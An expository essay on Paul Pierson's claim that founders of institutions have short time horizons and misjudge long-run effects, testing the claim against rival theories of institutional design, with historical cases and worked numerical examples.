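# Short time horizons in institutional design and their unintended long-run consequences

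## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Institutional design is the deliberate making of lasting rules about who may decide what, and how. These rules usually take the form of constitutions, treaties, statutes or company charters. Paul Pierson, an American political scientist, has argued since the 1990s that the people who found institutions often focus mainly on short-term interests, foresee long-term effects badly, and so lose control of what they have made. He is disputing an assumption, common in political science, that founders plan for the long run and that their rules then work roughly as intended.

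*The Path to European Integration* (Pierson, 1994) gives Canada as one example. By Pierson's account, the designers of the Canadian federation wanted a strong central government, partly because they blamed decentralisation for some of the horrors of the American Civil War. They left the provinces in sole charge of many activities that seemed trivial at the time, including hospitals. Those powers became important when governments later took on social policy and economic management, and Canada ended up far less centralised than the United States.

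### Where the claim comes from

The best-known precursor of the argument is the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton gave five reasons why purposeful action so often has consequences people did not foresee. People may lack the knowledge to foresee them. They may reason badly, typically by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they never consider the later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their basic values may require an act regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change the behaviour it describes. In Merton's example, Marx's forecast of deepening misery among workers encouraged labour organising, which made the forecast less true.

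The immediacy of interest differs from the other sources because the actor could have foreseen the consequences but did not look. It is also the source closest to Pierson's claim about short horizons, though he attributes the short-sightedness to elections. He developed the claim in *The Path to European Integration*, which became a journal article in 1996; in two articles from 2000, *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* and *The Limits of Design*; and in a book, *Politics in Time* (2004).

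### Institutions, horizons and paths

The economist Douglass North defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", a definition Pierson borrows. It covers customs as well as laws. A test of founders' aims needs a narrower definition, because customs such as shaking hands have no founder whose plan could fail. Merton likewise preferred to study organised action, because people who organise formally usually have to state a purpose. Here, an institution means a lasting set of rules, mainly formal and deliberately made, that settles who may decide what, and how. A founder is anyone who helps set those rules, including legislators, treaty negotiators, regulators and people who start companies.

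A founder's time horizon is how far into the future he or she considers the effects of a choice. Economists express the same idea as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future effects lose weight in a decision. An effect twenty years away keeps about 55 per cent of its weight at a discount rate of 3 per cent, but less than 3 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent, so the founder is practically ignoring it.

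The assumption that Pierson attacks often takes the form of a functional explanation, which accounts for an institution by the useful effects it now has. *The Limits of Design* gives the general form as "X exists because it serves function Y". Pierson thinks this is a fair starting point but not enough, because an analyst with a little ingenuity can find a function for nearly anything, and finding one does not show that it brought the institution about. For example, Merton suggested in his later work that the Hopi rain dance, which does not produce rain, might persist because it strengthens the group's identity. It may have that effect, but if no dancer dances for that reason, the explanation still lacks a mechanism. Merton's account of the American political machine does include a mechanism. The boss hands out favours, the recipients repay him with support, and the machine survives as long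 as both sides gain. Pierson allows two mechanisms for formal institutions. Either the founders foresaw the useful effect and designed for it, or learning and competition improved the institution afterwards.

The remaining term is path dependence, which scholars use loosely. In the broad sense, it means only that earlier events affect later ones, which hardly anyone would deny. Pierson uses a narrower sense, close to that of the political scientist Margaret Levi, in which a country that has started down a track finds it very hard to turn back. In Pierson's version, turning back also keeps getting harder. Levi compares the process to climbing a tree, where a climber can move from one branch to another but tends to follow the one she started on.

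A standard model of such a process is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. Over many draws the share of red settles down, but nobody can predict where, because every final share is equally likely. Early draws affect the share most; once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more draw moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If institutions behave like this, a small, hurried choice at the founding can matter more than a large, careful one thirty years later.

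### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

Merton's 1936 essay was about effects that nobody foresaw. In his later and more famous book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used "unanticipated" and "unintended" interchangeably, and most social scientists have followed him. Frank de Zwart objected to this in a 2015 paper, "Unintended but not unanticipated consequences". An unintended effect may still be foreseen, and treating the two words as synonyms hides effects of this kind. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, does not intend its side effects but knows about them and accepts them for the sake of the cure. De Zwart calls such effects "permitted outcomes".

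De Zwart's main political example is China's one-child policy. By 2010 Chinese parents were having 118 boys for every 100 girls, and scholars commonly described the imbalance as an unintended consequence of the policy. De Zwart cites the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who found that officials had seen the danger, went ahead, and forbade researchers to discuss it. Her evidence shows that party propagandists knew rural couples might abandon or kill infant daughters. It does not show that they predicted a ratio of 118 to 100, which also owed much to ultrasound scanning, a technology that spread in China only after the policy began. So the officials foresaw the kind of harm but perhaps not its size, and the same may be true of many "unforeseen" effects of laws.

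People in power have a motive to present consequences they foresaw as unforeseen. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst, found that advisers had told American presidents in detail what was likely to happen in Vietnam, and that the presidents went on because the alternatives looked worse in the short run. He was disputing the popular belief that they had entered the war by accident, through a series of small steps that they hoped would work. *Unintended by Design* similarly argues that talk of "unintended consequences" in technology serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns.

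The distinction helps test Pierson's claim. If founders foresaw a distant harm and accepted it for a near-term gain, that is evidence of a short horizon and evidence *against* poor foresight. A critic who calls every unwelcome result an "unintended consequence" will count the same case as evidence of both.

### Four links that can fail separately

It helps, then, to cut the claim into four links: short horizon, misjudgment, persistence and mismatch.

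Founders have a short horizon if they give the most weight to near effects. The claim that they do is weakened when they accept a burden now for a benefit that arrives after they have left office, as when a government raises pension contributions today to cover a shortfall thirty years away. Such a case counts only if a near-term benefit doesn't explain the decision, since the same government might be pleasing its creditors this year. Neglect of an effect supports the claim only if the effect was foreseeable, because ignoring something nobody could have predicted doesn't show impatience.

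Misjudgment means that founders predict distant effects poorly. Testing it requires comparing what they expected at the time, preferably as recorded in writing, with what then happened. The link fails if their expectations were roughly correct. It is also weaker if they predicted distant effects no worse than near ones, because the problem would then be poor forecasting in general and have little to do with the long run.

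The rules must also stay in place, which is the link called persistence. Cases where founders or their successors notice a bad effect and promptly repeal or rewrite the rule are evidence against persistence. Rules may last because of path dependence, but they also last because people still like them or because nobody has found the time to change them. A rule can also stay the same on paper while it works differently in practice. State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters, but Pierson notes that the legislatures had already lost control of senators by then.

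Mismatch means that the lasting effects differ from those the founders wanted. There is no mismatch if, decades later, an institution still does what its founders told one another it should do. A mismatch need not be bad. Merton warned against assuming that unforeseen effects are undesirable, and many Canadians are presumably happy with strong provinces.

When the links are considered separately, the Canadian case supports misjudgment, persistence and mismatch rather well. It gives little support to short horizon, because the men who designed the federation to avoid a civil war were looking a long way ahead. They still failed, so curing politicians of short-sightedness would not have helped them.

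Short horizons also fit awkwardly with the idea of mismatch. A founder who cares only about the next election has no wishes about 2060, so the institution's effects in 2060 cannot conflict with what the founder wanted. Pierson calls such effects "by-products". Effects of the Canadian kind are different because they went against something the founders actively wanted, and "founders seldom get what they wanted" is strictly true only of these.

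### What founders wanted, and how often they got it

Measuring a mismatch requires knowing what the founders intended, which is hard to establish because there are usually many founders and they disagree. Suppose three parties each want a different court and settle on a fourth design that none of them would have chosen alone. The court differs from what each party wanted on the day they sign, even though nobody misjudged anything. It is fairer to compare how the court later works with how the parties expected their compromise to work.

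Founders may also hide their aims. Faguet (2025), in *Complexity in Institutional Reform*, argues that politicians build reforms around private goals, which they often leave unstated and which may be unrelated or even opposed to the public goal. He uses this to explain why short-sighted politicians all over the world take up deep reform even though its effects are slow and unpredictable. If he is right, a decentralisation law that fails to improve local services may have done exactly what its sponsor wanted, for instance by weakening a rival. The law's outcome would then be a mismatch with its stated goal but not with the sponsor's private one.

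The test needs evidence of the founders' aims from the time of founding, such as drafts, minutes, private letters, recorded votes and forecasts, because those aims cannot be reliably inferred from the results. Pierson complains that scholars of European integration can almost always find, after the event, some set of government preferences that fits whatever happened. Those who argue, as he does, that outcomes were unintended can make a similar mistake. If they take the loftiest sentence of a preamble as the founders' intention, they will find that nearly every institution has fallen short of it. Merton noted in 1936 how hard it is to tell truth from rationalisation when people declare afterwards that they had intended an outcome all along. Even evidence from the time of founding requires some care, since a speech in a ratification debate is advocacy.

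Pierson writes that institutional evolution is "rarely subject to tight control", which is a claim about a proportion. Examples cannot establish a proportion if the author picked them because they were striking. Canada appears in the literature because its case is surprising. Scholars seldom write about a drainage board that has worked as planned since its founding, and they tend to overlook an institution that its members abolished after three years. A good case can show that an effect happens and how it happens, and a single counterexample can disprove a claim that something always happens. Supporting "rarely" requires counting cases from a list compiled without regard to outcomes, such as every law that a parliament passed in a given decade. One also has to decide beforehand which effects matter, because every sizable institution has some effect that nobody foresaw.

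Each of the four links could hold for most institutions while all four held together for only a minority. If each link held for 80 per cent of institutions and the links were independent, all four would hold together for about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The links are surely not independent, and depending on how they overlap, the share could be anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent.

The same question now applies to the rules for artificial intelligence. Since 2015, AI companies and governments have quickly founded institutions, including company charters, safety frameworks (a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards) and laws with compute thresholds (numbers of total training operations above which extra duties apply to a model). The people writing these rules work under pressure from competitors or voters, and the technology can change substantially between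 a rule's draft and its first use, so it is easy to suspect both short horizons and misjudgment. Many of them have also published their reasons, which gives historians a better record to judge the results against than they have for most institutions. But the oldest of these rules are barely a decade old, and some may not last long enough for anyone to learn what their long-run effects would have been.

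## The theoretical argument for a gap between founders' aims and later effects

Pierson makes the general argument most fully in *The Limits of Design*. He begins with the complaint that his fellow political scientists had learned a good deal about what institutions do but much less about where they come from, and so tended to rely on functional explanations.

### Explaining institutions by their effects

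Pierson finds this habit in several fields. Some scholars of international relations say that governments set up international bodies because these make agreements easier to reach and police. Some students of European integration say that the member states have a common court because they needed a neutral party to monitor their agreements. Many of these accounts borrow from the economist Oliver Williamson, who explained the structure of firms as an effort to reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of making, checking and enforcing deals.

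To show how easily such accounts can be fitted to any outcome, Pierson cites Peter Lange's study of the Maastricht Treaty's social protocol, which most member states of the European Community signed in the early 1990s. Lange argued that the poorer states had agreed to it in exchange for side payments, meaning benefits they received elsewhere. Pierson thinks this may well be true, but notes that Lange gave no evidence of such an exchange.

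An institution's later effects can explain why its founders designed it as they did only if they chose the rules for the sake of results, cared about results far in the future, and predicted those results fairly well. Pierson gives reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

### Founders who do what seems appropriate

Sociologists have long argued that founders often choose an institution's form because it seems proper, without much thought about whether it will work. A new state might create a science ministry because respectable states have one, even though the country has hardly any scientists. The main evidence is that very similar organisations appear in very different countries, a pattern sociologists call institutional isomorphism. If founders were looking for whatever worked best in local conditions, these organisations would probably vary more.

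Pierson notes that sociologists disagree about how much of institutional design is explained by copying for the sake of respectability. Similarity between institutions is only weak evidence of such copying, because a form would also spread if it worked well nearly everywhere or if foreign lenders insisted on it. But founders who do copy a form for respectability may end up with a rule that suits their country badly. Neither impatience nor poor forecasting causes this mismatch, since the founders wanted respectability and got it as soon as they adopted the form.

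### Short horizons

Pierson's best-known illustration of short horizons is a remark by David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director. According to Pierson, an adviser asked Stockman in 1981 to address the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension system, and Stockman replied that he had no interest in wasting political capital on a problem that would arise in 2010. Pierson considers the remark unusual only for its candour.

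Pierson cites a book by the journalist William Greider that, according to The New York Review of Books, reprints in full Greider's December 1981 *Atlantic* article on Stockman. The economist David Henderson, who joined the Reagan administration at about that time, discussed the article in a 2012 post on Econlib. By his account, Stockman was talking to Greider about a bill by Jake Pickle, a Democratic congressman from Texas, to raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 68 between 1990 and 2000. Stockman preferred to cut benefits almost immediately, and said he would not "spend a lot of political capital solving some other guy's problem in 2010". He was ignoring the distant problem, but his short horizon probably had more to do with the budgets he was responsible for than with voters, since an official who was mainly afraid of the next election would have been unlikely to cut pensions at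 once.

Members of Congress, who did have to face voters, were more willing to deal with the distant problem. Stockman later wrote that by April 1981 a higher retirement age had become "everyone's favorite Social Security reform fetish". Two years later Pickle got an increase to 67 into law, to be completed only in 2027. Legislators with a long horizon could have supported this change, but so could a politician who cared only about the next election, because nobody would have to wait longer for a pension until many years after the vote. The case is therefore weaker evidence for either side than it first appears.

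Pierson argues that politicians have short horizons because voters judge them on recent results. A politician who faces re-election in two years has little reason to care about effects that arrive in ten, unless those effects are already a political issue or the seat is safe. Pierson also distinguishes politicians who don't care about the distant future from those who do but act the same way because they believe nothing they do now will change it, for instance because they expect the next government to undo their work.

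Rational-choice scholars, who explain politics by assuming that individuals pursue their goals efficiently, have suggested three devices that might lengthen time horizons. The simplest is a far-sighted principal (someone on whose behalf another person acts). If voters or interest groups care about the distant future and can monitor politicians, even a politician who only wants to win will have to consider the long term.

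A credible commitment is a promise that the promiser has made hard to break, which reassures people who doubt that a present decision will last. A king who wants to borrow has good reason to promise repayment before he gets the money and to break the promise afterwards, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Lenders can foresee this, so they refuse to lend. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that English monarchs solved the problem by giving up much of their financial power to Parliament, which made it harder for the crown to default and therefore easier for it to borrow. Independent central banks may work in a similar way.

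The remaining device is the overlap of generations within an organisation. A party leader close to retirement may be tempted to sacrifice the party's reputation for one last victory. But the leader still needs the support of younger colleagues who expect to run the party later, and they can make that support depend on how well the leader protects the party's future.

Pierson sees the last two devices as complementary, since overlapping generations can explain why someone cares about the future and commitments can explain how that person can affect it. He also accepts that these arguments have some force. Governments do not usually confiscate private property when they need cash, and lobbyists mostly avoid lying to legislators because a reputation for honesty is worth more to them than one vote.

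However, a founder with a very short horizon may have good reasons to create a very durable institution, so a lasting commitment doesn't prove that its founder was patient. The king who accepts Parliament's control gets his loan this year. Pierson himself observes that people who bind themselves can often do better "in the short run as well as the long run".

Pierson expects the devices to work less well in politics than in markets. Someone who owns a firm and neglects its future loses money now, because buyers will pay less for it, whereas nobody can sell a share in a pension reform. The devices also work only if someone can notice and punish bad behaviour. In politics, results are hard to measure, many people share responsibility for them, and the official who took the decision has often moved on before they appear. Voters who do identify a culprit have only one vote to express their views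 on every issue. The optimistic research on commitments is mostly about budget deficits and monetary policy, and Pierson thinks this is because performance in those areas is easy to measure and responsibility is fairly clear. He considers them untypical.

Bob Jessop, a sociologist who wrote an introduction to the Polish translation of Pierson's article, objects that real markets don't behave as economic theory describes. He has a point, and Pierson deliberately leaves open whether economists are right about firms. But if firms are short-sighted too, that makes politics less unusual without making the founders of political institutions any more far-sighted.

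Pierson adds that the devices often work worst, or not at all, when people are creating important new institutions. A party needs a settled career ladder before it can discipline its leaders, and a court must already exist to hold a government to its promises. This seems right for a new state or a country after a revolution, but it applies much less to a legislature that sets up one more agency, because the old parties, courts and committees remain. Pierson concludes only that founders fairly often have short horizons, and that scholars should find out how long the horizons were in each case before they explain an institution by its later benefits.

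### Effects that founders fail to foresee

Founders who want results and look far ahead may still mispredict them. One reason is that modern societies contain more and more people and organisations that depend on one another, and the connections between them grow faster than their number. Doubling the number of organisations from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

Pierson describes two consequences. The first is that overloaded officials decide without enough time or information and hand many decisions to experts. The second is that measures affect areas they were not designed for. European governments, for example, watched the major treaties closely but had less control over the many decisions made between them. The political scientist Gary Marks found that the British government had failed to anticipate how much influence the European Commission would gain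 over regional spending because the Commission managed the process and knew the details better.

People also make systematic errors when they try to learn from experience. Pierson relies on a review by the organisational scholars Barbara Levitt and James March, who found that people overestimate the likelihood of events that happened, especially recent or striking ones, and take too little notice of how small their sample is. People also look for causes close to the effect in time and place, assume that important events must have important causes, and are too ready to think that someone intended what happened.

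Pierson predicts from this that founders will concentrate too much on dramatic failures in the recent past. The founders of Canada, who had just watched the American Civil War, fit the prediction well. But one can find some recent disaster behind almost any constitution, so a stricter study would need to test whether founders neglected dangers that were just as serious but had not happened lately.

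Surprises in a constitution may not cancel out the way errors tend to among millions of investors or survey respondents, because a country has only one constitution and a single surprise in it can be very large. Early accidents may also reinforce themselves, as in the Pólya urn.

The political theorist Robert Goodin offers a more constructive answer. Founders know that accidents will happen, so they can try to build institutions that will withstand them. Pierson agrees that this knowledge affects how founders design, but it does not show how often institutions will still go wrong, or how to build one that adapts well. Goodin's point does complicate the test for misjudgment. A founder who includes an easy amendment procedure has in a sense planned for unforeseen problems, so it would be unfair to count every later amendment as a mistake.

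### Why patience is not enough

Short horizons and bad forecasts can lead to the same wrong choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a founder has to choose between two rules. Rule A brings a benefit of 10 now and a loss of 2 in every later year. Rule B brings a benefit of 1 now and in every later year. The founder gives next year a weight of *w*, the year after a weight of *w*², and so on. If the rule lasts indefinitely, the weights of the later years add up to *w*/(1 − *w*). The founder therefore values rule A at 10 − 2*w*/(1 − *w*) and rule B at 1 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

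| Weight on each further year | Value of rule A | Value of rule B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | A |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.9 | −8 | 10 | B |

The founder chooses A whenever *w* is below 0.75, which means a steep discount rate of more than about 33 per cent a year. Elections can produce the same choice without such a high rate. A politician who gives full weight to the next two years and none to anything later will value A at 6 and B at 3. If the next election were four years away, the values would be 2 and 5, and the politician would choose B.

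The patient founder, with *w* at 0.9, can still choose the worse rule if the forecast is wrong. Rule A is better by 9 today, and B is better by 3 in every later year. The later years have a total weight of 9, so B's true advantage over all of them is 27. The founder will choose A if he or she underestimates the yearly gap by more than 2, and so believes it is less than 1. For instance, a founder who expects a yearly loss of only 0.5 from A and a yearly gain of only 0.3 from B will value A at 5.5 and B at 3.7.

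Greater patience protects against some errors. With *w* at 0.99, the founder chooses A only if the estimated gap is below about 0.09, so it takes a larger error to produce that choice. But patience doesn't help a founder who wrongly thinks that A will also do better in the later years. Such a founder will choose A at any value of *w*, and giving the future more weight will make the choice seem more justified.

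### Why competition and learning correct so little

A bad choice at the start would matter less if some later process removed institutions that work badly. Economists often rely on such a process when they study firms. They can treat managers as if they were well informed, because badly organised firms lose customers to better ones and because managers learn from their mistakes. Williamson was confident that managers learn: "Once the unanticipated consequences are understood, these effects will thereafter be anticipated". He thought the firm could then change its organisation to suit.

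Pierson thinks both processes are much weaker in politics, and he is surest about competition. Workers with a bad boss can look for another job, and an inventor can put a better product on the market, but citizens who dislike their electoral law cannot choose to vote under a different one. States compete with one another, but each survives or fails with all its institutions together. Parties also compete, but all the parties in a country do so under the same rules. Competition therefore seldom tests any single institution. Pierson adds that weak and outdated states now survive more easily than they did when the modern European states were forming.

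Learning is harder to dismiss, because governments do learn some things by trial and error. But politics has nothing like a price. People who buy a car find out fairly soon whether it is any good, and if they buy several they can compare them. Voters who want to know whether a school reform worked have to wait years, separate its effects from everything else that happened, and agree with other voters on what "worked" should mean. Most voters pay attention to politics only now and then.

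People also tend to accept information that confirms what they already believe and filter out much of the rest, so a mistaken idea about politics may grow stronger with time. Pierson allows that learning can happen but concludes that nobody should take it for granted.

### Why errors last

Even when people have learned that a rule works badly, they have to get it changed. Many rules have several veto points, where somebody can block a change. The European Union requires unanimity for some changes, and an amendment to the US Constitution needs several large majorities. Rules usually get harder to change further up the hierarchy, from ordinary laws to constitutions.

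Founders often create these obstacles on purpose, sometimes to bind themselves, as the English monarchs did, and sometimes to bind their successors. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that politicians who set up a public agency "do not want 'their' agencies to fall under the control of opponents", who may win the next election. Often the only way to prevent this is to make the agency so independent that its founders cannot control it either.

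This is hard to reconcile with short horizons, since a founder who doesn't care about the future has no reason to protect an agency from the next government. Pierson admits this in a footnote and suggests that the worry is more common among interest groups than among politicians. Even a fairly short-sighted founder may also have a motive to protect the agency, because the feared opponents may be only two years from power. But protections strong enough to last two years may well last fifty. Founders can thus make an institution permanent without having thought much about its long-run effects.

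The founders' successors may also want something different, so a gap can open even if nobody misjudged anything. Pierson treats this as a separate source of lost control in his work on Europe, where each new government inherits a large body of shared European law that it did not choose and cannot discard.

A rule becomes even harder to change as people adapt to it. The economist Brian Arthur identified four features that help a technology keep an early lead, and North argued that institutions have them too. If something is expensive to set up, people have a reason to keep using it. They also get better at using it with practice. It may become more useful as more people use it, as a telephone network does. And if people expect it to win, they prepare for that, which helps it win.

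Pierson's example is the growth of American suburbs. After the Second World War, housing and transport policies encouraged people to live far from where they worked and shopped. Families bought houses on that basis and firms built for them. Later governments had fewer options in fields as distant as energy policy and school desegregation, because so many people had arranged their lives around these policies.

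In 1994 Pierson called such investments "sunk costs", but had rejected the term by 2000. To an economist, a sunk cost is money that nobody can recover and that should therefore not influence the next decision. A house in the suburbs, however, remains useful as long as the roads and fuel prices suit it. Its owner therefore has a rational reason to oppose a change of policy, even if a different policy would have been better at the start.

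Suppose rule A from the example above is in force, and a later government can replace it with B by accepting an immediate, one-time loss of 5. The gain is 3 in every later year, which is worth 27 to a government with *w* at 0.9 and only 3 to one with *w* at 0.5. The patient government will make the change and the impatient one will not. If people have adapted to A for so long that the loss is now 30, neither will. Short horizons therefore do harm both when founders choose the rule and when their successors decide whether to replace it.

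Pierson mentions another source of persistence, which has no counterpart in Arthur's work on technology. People who hold political authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour. A group that starts with a slight advantage may become so dominant that its opponents stop challenging it, and the result can look like agreement from outside.

He cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's work as evidence that organisations last. She identified every voluntary association in the United States that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that share for groups open to only one sex. There had been 58 since the 1830s, and 26 of them were still that large in the late 1990s. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years. The list contains only associations that had already grown very large, so we cannot tell from it how long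 new organisations usually last. Associations are also not quite the same as the rules that founders write for a state.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that much of this should be called failure. They argue that if people chose as well as they could with the information they had, and no feasible improvement was available then or now, the outcome was unavoidable and there is little point in calling it inefficient. Avoidable mistakes would matter more, but they think markets prevent most of these, because investors can profit by backing the option with better long-term prospects. Pierson replies that investors cannot profit this way from political institutions, because nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for a better electoral law. He grants that policymakers should worry mainly about what they can improve, but scholars who want to explain a country's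 present institutions also need to know about the unavoidable mistakes.

### How much the argument claims

Governments can sometimes reverse course where a market could not. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system. Each person could switch fairly easily if everyone did so at the same time, and a law could arrange that. He doubts that governments will often do the same where the change is harder, and says that fundamental reforms attract attention because they are rare.

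Later scholars have paid more attention to gradual change. *Explaining Institutional Change*, a 2010 book edited by James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, examines institutions that changed little by little while groups continued to struggle over them. Giovanni Capoccia, another political scientist, argues that some institutions give the people in charge power over the timing of reform, which lets them delay, divert or prevent such change. If gradual change is common, persistence is weaker than Pierson's argument suggests. But the founders do not regain control, because the people who reshape the institution usually have aims of their own.

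Pierson's doubts about founders do not rule out a functional explanation based on later improvement. Such an explanation requires strong learning or competition, and rules that people can change without great difficulty. Under these conditions, an institution may work well even if its founders were careless.

He thinks that favourable conditions of one kind or another are fairly common, though not so common that scholars can assume them. The theory cannot establish how common they are. Pierson noted in 2000 that political scientists had done very little systematic work comparing rival explanations of institutional origins in different settings.

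## Rival theories of how founders choose

Some scholars who disagree with Pierson think that founders expect surprises and prepare for them. Others accept that founders are selfish and hurried but think they get roughly what they wanted.

### Founders who plan for surprises

The most direct challenge comes from the study of treaties and international organisations. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue that states create these bodies to advance their own goals and look ahead when choosing the rules. On this view, treaties differ because they address different problems. Negotiators consider how many states are involved, whether members will be tempted to cheat, how to share the gains, and how much they do not know.

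States' uncertainty about the future matters most for Pierson's argument, and they can respond to it by making an agreement flexible. An escape clause lets a member suspend an obligation in an emergency, such as a sudden surge of steel imports, while the rest of the treaty stays in force. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the members renew it, which forces them to reconsider the whole bargain. States have typically given commodity agreements a first term of five to seven years. To write such clauses, founders need only recognise that they can't forecast the steel market in 2040. They will still make mistakes, but the clauses should keep those mistakes from lasting.

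Eight studies in a special issue of the journal *International Organization* tested this theory on subjects from prisoners of war to air travel. In the closing article, *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) report that nearly 70 per cent of the findings strongly supported the predictions they had made before the studies began, and about 11 per cent strongly contradicted them. All five studies that examined flexibility found, as predicted, that states choose more flexible rules when they are less certain about the world, but the prediction that states restrict membership where cheating is a danger failed in all three studies that tested it.

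The 70 per cent is not a success rate for treaties in general. The contributors discussed only the predictions their own research addressed, and two of the eight studies were mainly mathematical models. The studies also compare a treaty's design with the problem its founders faced, and seldom with its effects decades later. An escape clause shows that the founders worried about surprises, but not that the clause could cope with the surprises that came. For example, the Bermuda agreements studied by John Richards, which regulated international air travel after the Second World War, allowed for some adjustment but did not survive intact when the United States deregulated its own airlines.

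Alexander Wendt (2001), in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, objects that knowing why states chose their past designs doesn't tell people making new institutions which designs work or which values they should serve. He also objects that the theory treats uncertainty as if it were risk. A gambler throwing dice faces risk, because he knows the possible results and the odds of each. In deeper uncertainty, nobody can give the odds or even list what might happen. For example, as far as anyone can tell, the founders of Canada never considered that hospitals might become a huge part of government.

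Koremenos and colleagues concede the point about risk. They answer that states do not build extensive institutions blindly, and that negotiators first try to agree on what the problem is, as they did in the early years of the global warming talks. This answer is reasonable for the problem under negotiation, but less reassuring about side effects in areas that nobody has raised.

An escape clause may help even in emergencies that nobody could have predicted. But the founders still have to guess which rules will need one and trust whoever will use it. In *Incomplete Designs*, Reich (2016) argues that reformers often overlook the problem of trust. They write a new rule because they distrust an institution's judgment, then leave equally fallible people to carry it out. For example, the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations was supposed to correct local bias by requiring governments to grant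 certain procedural rights to foreigners they arrest. In the United States, much of the work fell to state and local governments, which often saw little benefit in protecting foreigners and repeatedly failed to make the necessary changes.

The treaty scholars' view of persistence is surprisingly close to Pierson's. They point out that Japan and Germany still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because they have been unable to reverse a decision the wartime allies made in 1944–45. But they also describe how states can choose between competing institutions, which citizens can rarely do at home. The countries that generate most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization, which had better means of enforcement, without having to reform the older body.

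Koremenos and colleagues also admit in a footnote that many attempts at design fail because states misread their situation or wrongly predict how others will react. Their theory is about what founders try to do, so it could be true even if founders often failed. Refuting Pierson on mismatch requires a stronger position, like the one Andrew Moravcsik takes on European integration. He thinks the main governments deliberately gave European bodies the powers they have.

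### Founders who expect to lose

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg offers a different reason to look ahead in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). A party that writes a constitution and expects to stay in power has little use for a strong court, which would only constrain it, but a party that may soon be in opposition wants a court that can restrain the next government. Ginsburg therefore compares a constitutional court to insurance, because the founders accept limits while they govern in return for protection if they lose power.

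His evidence comes mainly from Asia. South Korea's parties negotiated a new constitution in 1987, shortly before a presidential election that no candidate could be sure of winning, and they created a strong constitutional court. In Mongolia, the former communist party dominated the drafting a few years later. The constitution let parliament reject the court's initial rulings, although the court could reconsider and have the last word. In Taiwan, where one party had dominated for decades, the court gained its independence slowly.

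An example with invented numbers shows how much patience the insurance requires. Suppose a strong court leaves a party worse off by 1 in each term the party governs and better off by 2 in each term it spends out of power. The party governs now and has an even chance of governing in each later term. The court then leaves it worse off by 1 now and better off by an average of 0.5 in each later term. The party will want the court only if it gives each term more than two-thirds of the weight it gives the term before. If its chance of governing in each later term falls to a quarter, the average gain rises to 1.25 and a weight of 0.45 is enough. If that chance is above two-thirds, the court is not worthwhile however patient the party is.

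The example suggests that fear of losing makes the danger more immediate, so even a fairly impatient party will give something up for protection. Ginsburg's theory is therefore compatible with short time horizons, although it is often taken to mean that fear of losing lengthens them. The main difference between his theory and Pierson's is about mismatch, because a court that protects the founders after they lose office is doing what they created it to do.

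But the founders cannot control the judges. Roh Tae-woo was the governing party's candidate in 1987 and won the presidency that year. In 1996, after he had left office, prosecutors put him on trial under a special law, which the constitutional court let stand. The court restrained later governments in other cases, so South Korea as a whole may have got what the negotiators wanted, but the court did not protect Roh, one of the people who had wanted it as insurance. A strong court in a competitive democracy also does not show by itself that its founders were thinking about losing.

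The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan thought that not knowing their own future positions could make founders fairer as well as more cautious. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), they argue that someone who cannot tell whether he will be rich or poor, in the majority or in the minority, when a rule applies to him has a selfish reason to choose a rule that would be tolerable in any of these positions. They call this condition a veil of uncertainty. Unlike the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", an imagined situation in which people choose principles without knowing who they are, it really exists, and the uncertainty grows the more general a rule is and the longer people expect it to last. A government that hopes to borrow next year will oppose a limit on borrowing that begins next year, but it might accept one that begins in twenty years, because nobody knows who will be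 governing then.

If they are right, poor foresight is useful, because founders who could predict exactly how a rule would affect them would bargain harder for their own side. But the veil affects only founders who care about the distant future. A founder who thinks two years ahead can usually see his own position. Some positions are also easy to predict. Delaware's delegates to the US constitutional convention in 1787 knew that their state would remain small, and they insisted on equal votes for the states. Reich therefore describes the veils behind which people make institutional decisions as partial. Buchanan's work would have been an obvious source for the scholars of rational design, who share his assumption that people pursue their goals rationally, but Wendt notes that it is absent from their project.

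### Founders who do not want the institution to work

All these theories assume that somebody wanted a successful institution. Terry Moe, whose work Pierson uses to explain why politicians protect agencies from their successors, argued in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) that this is often false of American agencies. A group that wants a new agency usually needs votes from people who don't. These opponents may be too weak to stop the law but strong enough to influence the agency's design, and they use that influence to make the agency work badly. They may ask for divided authority, slow procedures or extra chances to appeal.

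The 1970 American workplace safety law is an example. Unions wanted the Department of Labor to run the whole system, while business groups wanted to take some of its powers away. Under the compromise, the department sets and enforces the rules, an independent commission hears employers' appeals, and a research institute belongs to a different department. On Moe's account, some members of Congress understood quite well how such a system would work. An analyst who assumes that everyone wanted safe workplaces might instead conclude that Congress misjudged it.

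The opponents may have been right about the agency's weakness without looking far ahead, because a slow procedure protects employers from the day the agency opens. Moe's theory is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that founders misjudged the results, and it does not rule out short horizons. The mismatch also remains for the unions, which got a weaker agency than they wanted, although the weakness would not have surprised them if they understood the bargain.

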